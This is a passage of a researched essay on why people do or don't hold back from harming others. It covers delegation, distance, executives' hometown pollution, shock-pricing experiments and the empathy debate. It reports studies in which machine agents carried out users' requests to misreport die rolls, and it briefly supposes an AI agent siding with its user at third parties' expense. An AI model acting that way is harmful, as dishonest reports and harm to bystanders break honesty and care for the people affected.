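Outsiders also seem more forgiving of people who act through others. *Dirty Work, Clean Hands* (Paharia, Kassam, Greene and Bazerman, 2009) described a drug company that either raised the price of a medicine itself or sold the rights to a smaller firm, which then raised it. People who read only one version judged the company less harshly when it acted through the smaller firm. This leniency disappeared when people compared the two versions. A manager who expects colleagues to see only the indirect version has less disapproval to fear, so an intermediary may weaken both guilt and the social pressure to behave well.

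Delegation does not always make people more selfish. The paper that summarises Hamman's experiments found that delegating to artificial agents encouraged cooperation in a game where group members must contribute to avert a shared loss. In that game, though, the person delegating is one of the potential victims, whereas the manager loses nothing when the charity's folder disappears.

### Delegating to a machine

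Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested how using a machine as an intermediary affects people's honesty. Participants in the United States saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned money according to the numbers reported, from one cent for a one to six cents for a six, so they could earn more by exaggerating.

In the first study, 597 people either reported the die rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each number, so anyone who wanted to cheat had to spell out the false report. Others chose one of three sets of example reports for the program to learn from: honest, occasionally exaggerated, or all sixes. The rest set a seven-position dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit".

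The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, whichever type of instruction was available, and the study's figures for machine use cover only them.

| How the rolls were reported | Honest participants, both studies | 95% interval, first study | 95% interval, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
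| By a machine following explicit rules | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
| By a machine given a goal on a dial | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Köbis and colleagues had predicted that people would cheat more when they instructed a machine with examples or a dial, because these let them profit from dishonesty without stating the lie. They connect this with moral disengagement. They had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75% when people wrote explicit rules. Someone who writes "if the die shows a two, report a six" can hardly claim not to know the result, so having a machine carry out the act may weaken restraint even when the instruction is clear.

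Only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so a person who set it at random would appear honest about 14% of the time, very close to the actual 15%. The size of the fall in honesty therefore partly reflects how Köbis and colleagues defined it. The direction of the effect is fairly secure, because the main findings also held when they analysed the size of the reported rolls and when they changed the labels at the ends of the dial.

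How vague the instruction is seems to matter more than whether a machine receives it. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. By their own account, about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, which was roughly the rate for explicit rules and far below the rate for the dial. There was no reliable evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than humans. Having to compose the request may make it harder for people to ignore what they are asking for, even though ordinary language can be as vague as a dial.

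The fourth study had a clearer victim. People earned money in a sorting task and then had to declare their income, with 35% of what they declared going to the Red Cross. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machine agents 82.9%, a statistically significant but small difference. In a further experiment, participants chose agents by their past reports, much as Hamman's principals could. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human.

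These results don't show that people cheated more because they were less aware of a victim. In the die-roll task, the only obvious loser was whoever paid the bonuses, and participants knew equally little about them in every condition. The conditions differed in how plainly participants had to state the dishonest act. Participants may have been protecting their view of themselves, or their reputation with the researchers, who could have compared each report with the roll on the screen. Köbis and colleagues also asked about moral emotions at the end of each study and found no clear pattern, so the results do not establish that delegation increases cheating by reducing guilt.

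Many instructions at work, like the dial, set a goal and leave the method open, such as "Free two terabytes by the end of the day." A manager who would balk at writing "delete the charity's folder, whether or not they use it" could comfortably give the shorter instruction to an employee or a machine. Reassuringly, in both the third and fourth studies, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves in future, including most of those who had cheated.

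### Drone crews

Military drones come close to a condition Milgram did not test, in which the learner is far away but clearly visible. The crew may be thousands of miles from the people they attack, but they can watch a man for days, see him with his family, and keep the camera on the site after the missile lands. If physical distance alone prevented guilt, these crews should be largely untroubled.

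Some drone operators are clearly troubled, though most research has measured general mental health rather than guilt. *An Analysis of Post-Traumatic Stress Symptoms in United States Air Force Drone Operators* (Chappelle et al., 2014) found that a small minority of the operators surveyed had symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. The rate was lower than among troops returning from deployment but higher than in operators' medical records, perhaps because some operators avoid reporting symptoms that could affect their careers.

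In *Mental Health Diagnoses and Counseling Among Pilots of Remotely Piloted Aircraft*, Otto and Webber (2013) found that drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft had similar rates of mental health problems after adjustment for differences such as age and previous deployments. Pilots of crewed aircraft are physically closer to the target but often see much less of the victim. The similar rates do not establish that these two differences cancel out, because the groups also differ in other ways. Pilots in the air face danger themselves, while drone crews may suffer from long shifts and from going straight home to their families after a strike.

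Moral injury is lasting distress over having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's own moral beliefs. It is more relevant here than post-traumatic stress, because people can have either post-traumatic stress or severe guilt without the other. Crew members' accounts of guilt about people they had watched fit the definition of moral injury, but they don't show how common it is.

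Guilt also does not necessarily lead to restraint. A crew member who feels terrible after a strike has still taken part in it, usually under orders and with others sharing the decision. The studies would be more informative about restraint if they recorded how often crews questioned or delayed a strike because of what they had seen. They give moderate support to the claim that distance does not prevent distress when people can see their victims, but almost none to the claim that seeing victims makes crews less likely to fire.

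### Whether distance itself matters

Physical distance probably has little effect of its own. Obedience among Milgram's participants ranged from 2.5% to 92.5% while the learner stayed in the next room, and proximity has only a weak effect in written scenarios that give everyone the same facts. A more plausible cause of weaker restraint is the information people lose with distance, though this must include more than facts. Being told that the learner had a weak heart did not noticeably restrain participants, but having him in the room apparently did. Seeing a victim's reactions as they happen may restrain people, and so may knowing that the victim can see them. Milgram's design cannot separate these two effects.

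Intermediaries probably weaken restraint by making people feel less responsible for the harm. Lost information cannot explain this effect either, because the participants who read out word pairs could hear the learner as well as those who pressed the switch, and the people who set a dial knew as much about who would pay as those who typed in their own reports. Miceli and Castelfranchi argue that guilt depends on believing that one has caused harm. If they are right, people may not feel guilty when they do not picture the harm, which is mostly an effect of distance, or when they do not regard it as their own doing, which is mostly an effect of intermediaries.

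Distance and intermediaries would need different remedies at the firm. If the charity moved to the other end of the country, a weekly call with its coordinator might preserve most of the operations employee's restraint. The call would help much less if her manager had hired a contractor to meet a storage target, even if the kitchen were across the road.

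## Victims in one's own community

The operations employee may feel tied to the charity's kitchen even if she never sees it, because she grew up in the town it serves or has relatives there. If physical distance weakens restraint mainly by cutting people off from what happens to the victim, a lasting social tie to a place might still restrain someone who moved away years ago.

Most of the field evidence concerns industrial pollution, which affects third parties living downwind. American factories that handle certain harmful chemicals must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every year how much of each they released, and the agency publishes the figures in its Toxics Release Inventory. The figures record what companies did rather than what managers think they would do, although the companies compile them themselves.

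Managers may keep plants near home cleaner for reasons other than concern for the neighbours. They may want a good name in the town, or their own families may breathe the air. Regulators may watch a company more closely where its owners live. Managers may also know more about nearby plants and so deal with problems sooner.

### Distant headquarters and family owners

Plants with distant headquarters release more toxic pollution. In early findings by the sociologist Don Grant, reported in the EPA's *Grantee Research Project Results*, plants with headquarters in another state released an average of 1.2 million pounds, weighted by toxicity. Plants with headquarters in the same state averaged 407,000 pounds, and companies with a single site averaged 80,000.

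Much of this gap may be unrelated to attachment, because large companies tend to have both bigger plants and more distant ones. Grant, Jones and Trautner (2004), in *Do facilities with distant headquarters pollute more?*, studied American chemical plants' reports for 2000 and again found higher average releases at plants with distant headquarters. Once they adjusted for the amount of chemicals on site and other influences, these plants released no more than the rest. That adjustment could hide part of the effect, though, if directors prefer to put their most dangerous processes far from home, because the extra chemicals on site would then be a result of distance.

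Plants with distant headquarters released significantly less pollution in places with more associations, churches and "third places" (informal meeting places such as cafes and barber shops). Grant's estimates for 1,859 plants imply that such a plant would release about 20% more than a comparable local one in a county with no associations, about 8% less in a county with ten, and about 24% less in a county with fifty. State programmes to inform residents about pollution made no detectable difference, so publishing the figures was apparently not enough.

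Churches and clubs may make a manager from elsewhere feel loyal to local residents, but they also give residents a place to organise complaints. Lee, in *Assessment of the varying impact of internal motivation and external pressures*, describes research predicting that distant owners will pollute less because local people scrutinise them more. Grant's data cannot separate the effects of loyalty and pressure, or rule out that the most polluting companies avoid places where residents are well organised.

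Owners of family firms often have roots where the company operates. Berrone, Cruz and colleagues (2010), in *Socioemotional Wealth and Corporate Responses to Institutional Pressures*, compared the environmental records of family-controlled and other public companies in a sample of 194 American firms between 1998 and 2002. The family-controlled firms had better records, particularly at the local level. The researchers attribute this mainly to the family's wish to protect its "socioemotional wealth", the non-financial value of owning the firm, such as the family's standing and identity.

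This explanation has more to do with local reputation than with concern for the neighbours. Luis Gomez-Mejia, who co-wrote the study, told Ruvinsky in *Unsoiled Reputations* that "the more anonymous it becomes, the more they can hide", where "they" are the people responsible for the pollution. On his account, owners hold back because the victims can identify them, whether or not the owners can picture any of the victims.

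A later study also fits reputation better than nearness as an explanation. Cruz, Larraza-Kintana and colleagues (2014), in *Are family firms really more socially responsible?*, argue that family ownership improves a firm's conduct towards outside groups but worsens it on internal social matters. If everyday contact produced care, a family's own employees should be among the first to benefit. Berrone's study cannot settle which explanation is right, because it compares different companies, and family firms may differ from others in their dealings with regulators, how well the owners know their plants, and how many relatives live nearby.

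### Where the chief executive grew up

In *CEO Hometown Preference in Corporate Environmental Policies*, Li, Xu and Zhu (2025) used a stronger design, comparing plants within the same company. They found that pollution was about 30% lower at plants near the chief executive's home town than at the company's other plants. Places with more of these plants had better environmental conditions and healthier residents.

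The 2022 draft, *CEO Hometown Favoritism in Corporate Environmental Policies*, put the difference at 20%, so the size of the effect depends somewhat on the method. For the draft, Li and colleagues traced the birthplaces of 680 chief executives, whose 485 firms had 6,120 plants. They compared plants owned by the same company in the same year, controlling for the number of employees and of chemicals at each plant. They also controlled for anything that affected every plant in a state or an industry that year. A strict new state law, for example, could not explain the result, because it would apply equally to plants whose chief executives came from elsewhere.

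In the draft, the home-town plants had about 10% more economic activity than the company's other plants, so lower output does not explain why they were cleaner. They had also taken more steps to avoid creating waste, such as changing materials or processes.

The appendix by Li and colleagues describes Edgar Woolard, a North Carolinian who ran the chemical company DuPont from 1989 to 1995. He called himself the company's chief environmentalist and set aside $1 billion a year for pollution control. Between 1989 and 1996, average releases from DuPont's North Carolina plants fell by about 32%, from 1.56 to 1.06 million pounds, while those from its other plants fell by about 20%, from 1.00 to 0.79 million. The North Carolina plants still released more than the others in 1996. Because they started out dirtier, they may also have had more easy reductions to make, so this single case is weak evidence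 of favouritism.

Andrikogiannopoulou, Ventouri and Yonker (2025), in *Not in my backyard*, followed individual plants as their distance from the chief executive's birthplace changed. They similarly found that toxic emissions fell at plants near the birthplace relative to those farther away. Again, the plants did this by generating less waste, not by shrinking.

### Attachment, reputation or self-interest

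Companies do not choose chief executives at random. A company in trouble with regulators in Ohio might appoint someone from Ohio and clean up its plants there, and the improvement would then be due to the company's plan rather than the new executive's feelings. The draft answers this objection with evidence that pollution rose at plants in an executive's home state when that executive left. A company is unlikely to replace its chief executive in order to pollute more there.

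That argument is good, but the evidence for departures is weaker than the evidence for arrivals. In a supplementary analysis for the published version, Li and colleagues separated a company's most important plants from the rest. When a chief executive from the area arrived, releases at the less important plants fell by about a third. When one left, they rose by an estimated 15 to 19%, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out no change. This need not count against attachment, because a plant that has switched to a safer process will probably keep it under the next executive. But it means the departures do little to rule out a deliberate clean-up. A better argument against that explanation is that releases fell no more at the company's important plants, where a clean-up planned by the board would make most sense.

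Chief executives might also cut pollution to protect themselves. Levine, Lin and Wang, in *Pollution and Human Capital Migration*, found that more executives left their firms when a plant that emitted toxic chemicals opened nearby, so executives apparently dislike living near pollution. But Li and colleagues found that plants in the headquarters state released more pollution than the company's other plants. Most chief executives presumably live near headquarters, so the plants there should be the cleanest if they were protecting their own households.

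They suggest that executives make less effort where many other plants also pollute, because cleaning up one plant hardly improves the air. Plants in the headquarters area had an average of ten others within 20 miles, compared with four for plants in the chief executive's home county. However, a parent protecting her own children would have as much reason to make less effort as an executive thinking of the neighbours. The explanation is also hard to reconcile with the finding by Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues that the birthplace effect was strongest in heavily polluted areas. The headquarters result therefore counts against the idea that executives were protecting their own households, though not decisively, and they may still have been protecting parents or siblings who had stayed in the home town.

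Neither team can rule out better information as an explanation. An executive who grew up in a town may know that the primary school is downwind of the plant. But this explanation hardly competes with concern for the neighbours. Knowing about the school lets the executive notice who would suffer, which is the first step towards restraint, but the knowledge would change nothing if the executive did not care about the children.

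Local reputation is the hardest explanation to exclude. The company's reputation is probably not the main motive, because shareholders do not seem to benefit. In the draft, home-town plants had the largest advantage at companies with weak corporate governance, where executives have more freedom to follow their own preferences. The advantage also shrank after the United States cut the top tax rate on dividends from 35% to 15% in 2003, which gave executives with large shareholdings more reason to pay out profits. These findings suggest a personal motive, but executives might spend the company's money on their home town either because they care about it or because they want to be liked there.

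Publicity seems to matter in other settings. Doshi, Dowell and Toffel found that when the EPA made companies disclose more chemicals, plants close to their headquarters improved more than distant ones. To separate concern for the community from concern for reputation, researchers would need to know whether executives also spare their home towns pollution that nobody can trace to them. The EPA's inventory cannot show this, since every release in it is public. Soil or water samples from before the EPA listed a chemical might show it.

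Real concern for people at home plausibly explains part of the difference, and the within-company comparisons make it hard to attribute all of it to regulators. Those comparisons do not measure how much of the rest comes from concern and how much from vanity.

### Who pays for the favour

In the draft, the advantage of home-town plants was also largest at companies with poor environmental records overall. The chief executives of these companies evidently knew how to reduce pollution and had access to the money to do so, but they reduced it mainly where they had grown up.

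They could have done worse by moving the pollution to other people's towns, as companies do under other kinds of pressure. Gibson (2016), in *Regulation-induced pollution substitution*, estimated that regulating an average plant's air emissions raised emissions at the same company's unregulated plants by 13%, which offset 57% of the reductions. Li and colleagues looked for a similar shift and found that a company's other plants did not pollute more when some of its plants were in the chief executive's home area. Andrikogiannopoulou and colleagues also found no sign that companies moved pollution from one place to another.

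So the favouritism did not leave people in other towns worse off, though they did not benefit from it. The shareholders, who are the chief executive's principals, bore most of the cost. In this case attachment restrained harm to some third parties but made the executive a slightly less faithful employee.

In vehicle inspection, empathy can instead lead to harm. When an inspector tests exhaust emissions, the car's owner is standing in the garage, perhaps worried about a repair bill. Passing a car that should fail is a kindness to the owner, but it exposes thousands of people the inspector will never meet to the exhaust. The management researchers Francesca Gino and Lamar Pierce studied this market and found that inspectors illegally passed the cars of customers they sympathised with, and were more willing to help the owners of ordinary cars than the owners of luxury ones.

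Inspectors also have a commercial reason to be lenient, because a customer whose car passes is more likely to come back. That alone would not explain why they favoured ordinary cars, since a luxury car's owner is presumably worth at least as much to the garage. If sympathy explains it, then inspectors harmed third parties because they felt for a particular person. The owner is the inspector's client and easy to picture, while each person who breathes the exhaust suffers a tiny share of the damage. Guilt can have a similar effect when someone makes amends to one person at a bystander's expense. An AI agent that sides too readily with its user might also harm third parties.

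The favoured insider can also be the employer. Umphress and Bingham (2011), in *When Employees Do Bad Things for Good Reasons*, examined unethical pro-organisational behaviour, which is wrongdoing that an employee intends to benefit the organisation. For example, a salesperson might hide a product's fault from customers so that the company meets its target. The salesperson may gain little and may even think of hiding the fault as loyalty.

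In *For the Sake of the Ingroup*, Chen, Sheldon and colleagues (2023) studied collectivism, the tendency to put a group's goals ahead of one's own. Their three studies in China and the United States included field and experimental data. More collectivist employees were less motivated to do wrong for their own benefit but more motivated to do wrong for the organisation's benefit. Commitment to the organisation's goals accounted for both effects, and their strength depended on how important being moral was to a person's identity.

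These results make it misleading to call such employees simply more or less ethical. A company that looked only at theft and false expense claims would conclude that collectivism made its staff honest, while its customers might find the opposite. Employers also have less reason to look for wrongdoing that benefits them, so harm to outsiders could continue for longer than theft from the employer, even if the two were equally common.

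Attachment to someone reliably gives a person a reason to protect them, but whether outsiders suffer depends on how the person does so. Chief executives could spend the company's money to reduce total pollution, so nobody downwind of another plant had to be harmed. An inspector who passes a failing car lets its exhaust into the air, and the salesperson's company profits only if customers do not learn about the fault.

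The operations employee has a milder form of the same problem, because her manager has asked her to free exactly two terabytes. If she spares the charity's folder because she knows the coordinator, she has to free another 300 gigabytes elsewhere, and the easiest place may be the files of a client whose initials she doesn't recognize. That client would be better off if she persuaded her manager to buy more storage.

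## Empathy and the weight given to another's pain

If the operations employee spares the charity's folder, she will have to look longer for space elsewhere. Whether she spares it depends partly on how much weight she gives the volunteers' trouble compared with her own. Psychologists have measured this weighting by offering people money in exchange for electric shocks, some delivered to themselves and some to a stranger.

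### A price for a stranger's pain

Crockett, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, asked people to trade profit for themselves against pain. The University of Oxford's *Most people would rather profit by harming themselves instead of others* describes the procedure. There were 80 pairs of adults, each with a decider and a receiver who did not know who their partner was. The researchers matched the shocks to each person's pain threshold to make them mildly painful but bearable. The decider sat alone at a computer and made at least 150 choices, such as between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15. The shocks were for the decider in half the choices and for the receiver in the other half, but the decider always got the money. At the end the researchers carried out one of the choices. Deciders knew that their choices would stay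 secret.

In the researchers' model, the value of taking the more harmful option is

V = (1 − κ) × Δm − κ × Δs

where Δm is the extra money and Δs is the number of extra shocks. The harm-aversion parameter κ (kappa) runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight the decider gives to pain relative to money. A decider with a κ of 0 would accept any number of shocks for more money. One with a κ close to 1 would give up a great deal of money to avoid a single shock.

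In a choice between 7 shocks for £10 and 10 shocks for £15, the more harmful option brings £5 more and three more shocks. With money counted in pounds, the value of that option to a decider with a κ of 0.3 is 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 3 = 2.6, which is positive, so that decider should take it. For a decider with a κ of 0.7, the value is 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 3 = −0.6, so that decider should refuse. The lowest payment each would accept per extra shock is κ divided by 1 − κ, which is about 43p for the first decider and £2.33 for the second. The offer of about £1.67 per extra shock falls between these two amounts.

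Real people are less consistent than this, so the model converts V into a probability of choosing the harmful option. Another parameter sets how sharply that probability changes with V. If this parameter is 1, the decider with the lower κ takes the offer 93% of the time, and the one with the higher κ still takes it 35% of the time.

Crockett and colleagues estimated κ separately for shocks to the decider and shocks to the receiver. For most people it was higher for the receiver. The average prices show the same pattern:

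| Choice | Shock to oneself | Shock to a stranger |
|---|---|---|
| Money given up to prevent one shock | 20p | 40p |
| Money required to add one shock | 30p | 50p |

Crockett and colleagues call this preference hyperaltruistic, which makes it sound more generous than it is, since the average participant would still hurt a stranger for 50p a shock. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* reports an online version with imaginary shocks, in which people chose the less harmful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would suffer and 37% when they themselves would. They therefore chose the more harmful option for the stranger in over half the trials. That proportion depends on the amounts of money offered, so it is weak evidence of how often people would do harm elsewhere.

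The basic result has been replicated, though the size of the difference varies. Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, found it again in two placebo groups. In one of them, the average price was 35p for a shock to oneself and 44p for a shock to someone else, a much smaller gap than before that only just reached statistical significance. Volz, Welborn and colleagues (2017), in *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, replicated the result independently with 63 people and a different task.

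They also added a condition in which the participant took the shocks and the other person got the money. Participants accepted these offers less often than any others. Those who gave up the most money to spare a stranger pain were no more willing than the rest to suffer pain for a stranger's profit. The deciders in the 2014 experiments were not especially generous either, giving an average of 20% of their winnings to charity when they had the chance. So people who are reluctant to do harm are not necessarily keen to help, which is another reason not to infer too much about restraint from experiments on donations.

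People in these experiments didn't know the receiver's name, face or history. They knew only that a specific person would be shocked, and that was apparently enough for them to give up money to prevent the shocks.

### Why the stranger's pain counts

κ is only an exchange rate between money and pain, so a high κ for others doesn't necessarily reflect empathy, though empathy is an obvious explanation. Yu, Siegel and Crockett (2018) point out in *Modeling Morality in 3‐D* that it could mean that others' pain seems worse than one's own, or that money earned by hurting them seems less worth having.

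One brain-imaging study favoured the explanation that people hold back from harming others for money because money gained that way appeals to them less. Parts of the brain associated with pain, the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex, responded when people expected somebody else to get a shock, but stronger responses there did not go with giving the stranger's pain extra weight. In people who did give it extra weight, the dorsal striatum, which helps to register the value of rewards, responded less to money earned by shocking others. If the finding is right, a person can hold back without sharing much of the victim's pain.

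One comparison by Volz and colleagues fits this explanation less well. If people disliked profiting from someone else's pain, they should mind the shocks less when the victim gets the money instead. But people accepted those offers about as often as offers that paid themselves. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, so people may still have some distaste for the profit.

The other evidence comes from Zhang, Ni and Li (2025), in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*. They gave 80 people the usual choices and also a version in which accepting more shocks meant losing less money. κ was higher for the stranger when people stood to gain, but not when they were trying to avoid a loss. The two versions differed in how strongly the stranger's shocks affected the decision, while the relative influence of money stayed much the same. In another experiment,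 the hormone oxytocin restored the extra care for the stranger in the loss version, and people who took it were more likely to see the task as one of harming others.

This matters for offices because many harmful decisions there are attempts to avoid a loss, such as a penalty for missing a deadline. An employee who thinks she is limiting damage may overlook the harm she causes. It would be worth testing this with ordinary workplace decisions, since laboratory choices about money and shocks differ greatly from choices about how to meet a storage target.

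Crockett and colleagues suggested in 2015 that the extra care might come from uncertainty. People know how bad a shock feels to them but can only guess how bad it feels to someone else, so they may allow a margin for error. This would also explain why people who gave the stranger's pain more weight took longer over decisions that affected the stranger. Such caution requires a belief about what the other person may feel, but doesn't necessarily require sharing the feeling.

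The 2015 experiments also tested drugs. Citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, raised the average price of a shock to someone else from 44p to 73p, and of a shock to oneself from 35p to 60p. People taking it did less harm to the receiver because they had become more averse to harm in general. An experimenter who had measured only the shocks to the receiver could easily have mistaken this for greater concern for others.

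There is good evidence that people will pay to avoid hurting a stranger, but much weaker evidence that they do so because they share the stranger's pain.

### Shocks given under orders

Crockett's deciders chose freely, but employees usually act on instructions. In *Obeying orders reduces vicarious brain activation towards victims' pain*, Caspar and colleagues (2020) studied brain activity when people hurt someone on another person's orders. Young (2020) describes the task in *When we follow orders to hurt someone, we feel their pain less*. The 40 participants, mostly women and averaging about 25 years old, worked in pairs and later swapped roles. One lay in a scanner and watched live video of the other's hand, which twitched when a shock arrived. Each shock earned the person in the scanner €0.05.

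In 60 trials, participants could decide whether to give a shock, and they gave an average of 23. In another 60, the experimenter decided and ordered a shock in half of them, and participants gave an average of 30. The comparison cannot show that orders made people crueller, because 30 was the number of shocks the experimenter ordered.

When participants gave a shock under orders, brain scans showed less activity in several regions that respond to other people's pain, including the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex. Activity was also lower in a pattern across the brain that researchers associate with guilt. Participants reported feeling less responsible and less sorry, and they rated the ordered shocks as less painful, although they knew that the intensity never changed.

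If perception can shift like this, an order might weaken restraint by changing how severe a person thinks the harm is, as well as how she feels about it. The operations employee might sincerely believe that losing the folder would inconvenience the charity less if her manager had told her to delete it. But participants may also have rated the shocks as mild to excuse what they had just done.

The scans cannot show that the weaker response makes people more willing to obey. Caspar and colleagues measured it while participants watched the shock arrive, after they had pressed the button, so it could not have influenced that press, though it might influence the next one. To find out, researchers would have to change the response and see whether people then refused more orders.

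The meaning of this brain activity is also uncertain. *Responsibility modulates pain matrix (2015)* notes that regions such as the insula respond to other negative emotions too, so a participant merely worried about being a bad person might produce a similar scan. The brain may also represent one's own pain and another's less similarly than the overlap in active regions suggests. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* found one brain pattern that tracked people's own pain and another that tracked the pain they saw, and neither predicted the other kind of pain better than chance. Whether language models represent another's pain as they do their own is a separate question.

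Activity in these regions sometimes correlates with better behaviour. *Responsibility modulates pain matrix* cites a study in which responses in the insula predicted who would help. Caspar and Beyer (2021) found that participants who gave more shocks when free to choose had less activity in areas involved in thinking about other people, perhaps because they were distancing themselves from the receiver. They did not find this pattern when participants were following orders. Both results are correlations, so the lower activity may not have caused participants to give more shocks. People who have already decided to take the money have a reason to stop thinking about the receiver's pain.

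In a later experiment, *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues, 2022), participants told somebody else to give the shocks, either by their own choice or by passing on the experimenter's order. In both cases, empathy-related brain regions responded less to the shocks than they had in people who pressed the button themselves. This suggests that managers feel less empathy when an employee carries out a harmful decision, even if the managers made that decision themselves. However, the people who pressed the button came from a separate study. The researchers also left 12 of the 40 participants out of the scan analysis because they had ordered fewer than five shocks in each condition, so the results exclude anyone who consistently refused to hurt the other person.

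In a companion experiment using electrodes on the scalp, commanders responded more strongly to the victim's pain when a robot carried out their order than when a person did. This fits the researchers' expectation that people can share responsibility more easily with another human than with a machine. It also complicates the finding by Köbis and colleagues that people cheat more when a machine does the reporting. A manager who hands a task to software may feel more responsible for the outcome than if a person had done it, and still give the instruction.

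### Signs and photographs in hospitals

If people are less careful to avoid harming someone they aren't thinking about, an employer could try reminding them of the potential victim. Hospitals have tried this with hand-washing, where neglect can cause an infection that may appear days later, after the nurse has stopped thinking about the patient.

In *It's Not All About Me* (2011), the management researchers Adam Grant and David Hofmann tested signs beside soap and gel dispensers in an American hospital. Some signs said that clean hands protect patients from disease, and others said that clean hands protect staff. Staff cleaned their hands more after the signs about patients went up, but the signs about their own health made no clear difference. This is better evidence about restraint than a questionnaire because Grant and Hofmann measured what people did at work.

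The signs may have worked by reminding staff of the patient they could harm, a few seconds before they entered the room. Staff can hardly have learned anything new from the signs. In *Understanding hand hygiene behaviour in the intensive care unit to inform interventions*, 17 of 26 people interviewed said that poor hand hygiene contributes to infection and bad outcomes for patients. Some staff also care a good deal about their own safety, such as a surgeon in *Understanding Hand Hygiene Behavior in a Public Hospital in Benin* who said that he washed his hands mostly to protect himself and his family.

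Besides empathy, overconfidence could explain the result. Grant and Hofmann thought that staff were overconfident about their own resistance to disease. Someone who believes she never gets ill will ignore a warning about her own health, but may accept that a frail patient is in danger. On this reading, staff already cared about patients, and the signs about patients worked because they were more credible.

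*The impact of activating an empathic focus during COVID19 on healthcare workers* (Sassenrath, Diefenbacher and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cleaning one's hands before touching a patient, which protects the patient, from cleaning them afterwards, which does more to protect the worker. This distinction could help to separate the explanations for why a sign works. If it works by arousing concern for the patient, it should mainly increase cleaning beforehand. A sign that merely reminded people about hygiene would probably increase both.

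Radiologists are farther from their patients, since they often read scans of people they never meet. In 2008 the Israeli radiologist Yehonatan Turner and colleagues presented a study in which they attached patients' photographs to CT scans. Radiologists said they felt more empathy for patients whose faces they could see. Three months later the researchers took scans in which the radiologists had reported unexpected findings and showed them to the same radiologists again without the photographs. This time the radiologists failed to mention most of those findings.

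The study's design exaggerates the effect. Radiologists vary from day to day in how many minor abnormalities they report. If researchers select only the scans where a radiologist reported one, the number of scans with a reported abnormality can only stay the same or fall on a second reading, with or without a photograph. To measure the effect properly, they would have to assign photographs at random and compare all the scans. Photographs also did not increase giving in the large replication by Majumder and colleagues, which is a further reason for caution.

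A photograph may also help for reasons unrelated to feeling. *Interpreting Radiographs with Concurrently Obtained Patient Photographs* (Tridandapani, Bhatti and colleagues, 2019) discusses photographs taken at the same time as the X-ray. Such a photograph might alert a radiologist to a bandaged leg, or show that the scan belongs to someone else. In intensive care, clinicians who saw personal photographs of their patients described a change of attitude. One wrote in a survey for *Using Photographs to Bring Dignity to Patients and Help Clinicians Find Meaning* that the pictures "makes you humanize the patient more". Such comments are presumably sincere, but they do not show that anyone made fewer mistakes.

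Of these interventions, the hand-washing signs have the best evidence. But they relied on hospital staff's concern for patients, whose welfare was already part of the job. A sign in a trading firm or a data centre would have to make employees care about third parties whose interests may conflict with the job, so it may not work as well.

### The case against empathy

Some critics think employers should not try to increase empathy at all. In *Against Empathy* (2016), the psychologist Paul Bloom uses the word to mean feeling what another person feels. He compares empathy to a spotlight because people feel it most readily for those who are attractive, nearby or similar to themselves. He also objects that it is insensitive to numbers, since nobody can feel the distress of two hundred people two hundred times as strongly as the distress of one. He would rather people relied on reasoning and a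 less personal kind of compassion.

The philosopher Jesse Prinz argues in *Is Empathy Necessary for Morality?* (2011) that people can judge an act to be wrong, learn moral rules and act on them without empathy. Somebody can condemn tax evasion without picturing a victim, and guilt or anger may motivate a person more strongly than sharing someone's pain does.

The best experimental evidence that empathy makes people partial comes from Daniel Batson, a psychologist who spent much of his career showing that empathy produces real altruism. He and his colleagues told participants about Sheri Summers, a fictional child with a terminal illness who was waiting for treatment, and let them move her ahead of other children who had a stronger claim. Participants were much more likely to do so if they had first imagined how she felt. The vehicle inspectors who passed cars that should have failed, out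 of sympathy for their owners, made a similar mistake.

Crockett's experiments give some support to Prinz's claim. People with psychopathy tend to lack empathy and behave badly, which many philosophers take as evidence that morality depends on empathy. But Crockett's participants with more psychopathic traits were less averse to shocks both for others and for themselves. They may have been insensitive to harm in general, in which case a lack of empathy would be only part of the explanation. These were ordinary volunteers with mild traits, though, and people with severe psychopathy may differ.

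Defenders of empathy reply that Bloom's criticism applies to sharing someone's distress, and that empathic concern does not depend on sharing it. In a 1981 experiment by Batson and colleagues, participants watched a woman apparently receiving shocks and could offer to take her place. When leaving was easy, those who mostly felt distress tended to leave, while those who mostly felt concern still tended to offer. The neuroscientists Olga Klimecki and Tania Singer later trained volunteers to share other people's suffering and found that videos of suffering then upset them more. After training in compassion, the same volunteers felt better and still cared about the people in the videos.

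This is a good answer to the worry that empathy exhausts people or drives them away, but a poor answer to the worry about partiality. Batson aroused empathic concern for Sheri Summers in his participants, who wanted her to get treatment and moved her ahead of other sick children on the list.

Concern for one person can probably extend to more people than it usually does, as defenders of empathy argue, but it probably doesn't become impartial as it spreads. Batson and colleagues found in 1997 that people led to feel concern for one member of a stigmatised group, such as a homeless man, afterwards thought better of the whole group. However, attitudes are easier to change than behaviour, and someone who felt better about homeless people in general could still favour the man they had heard about.

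The complaint about numbers is harder to assess. In Crockett's model each additional shock counts as much as the last, and the version that also allows for loss aversion correctly predicted about 84% of choices in the 2015 experiments. People can evidently keep track of the amount of harm to one stranger, but Bloom's complaint is about the number of victims, which these experiments never varied. A useful extension would divide the same total number of shocks among one, five or twenty receivers. If Bloom is right, κ should fall as the number of receivers rises.

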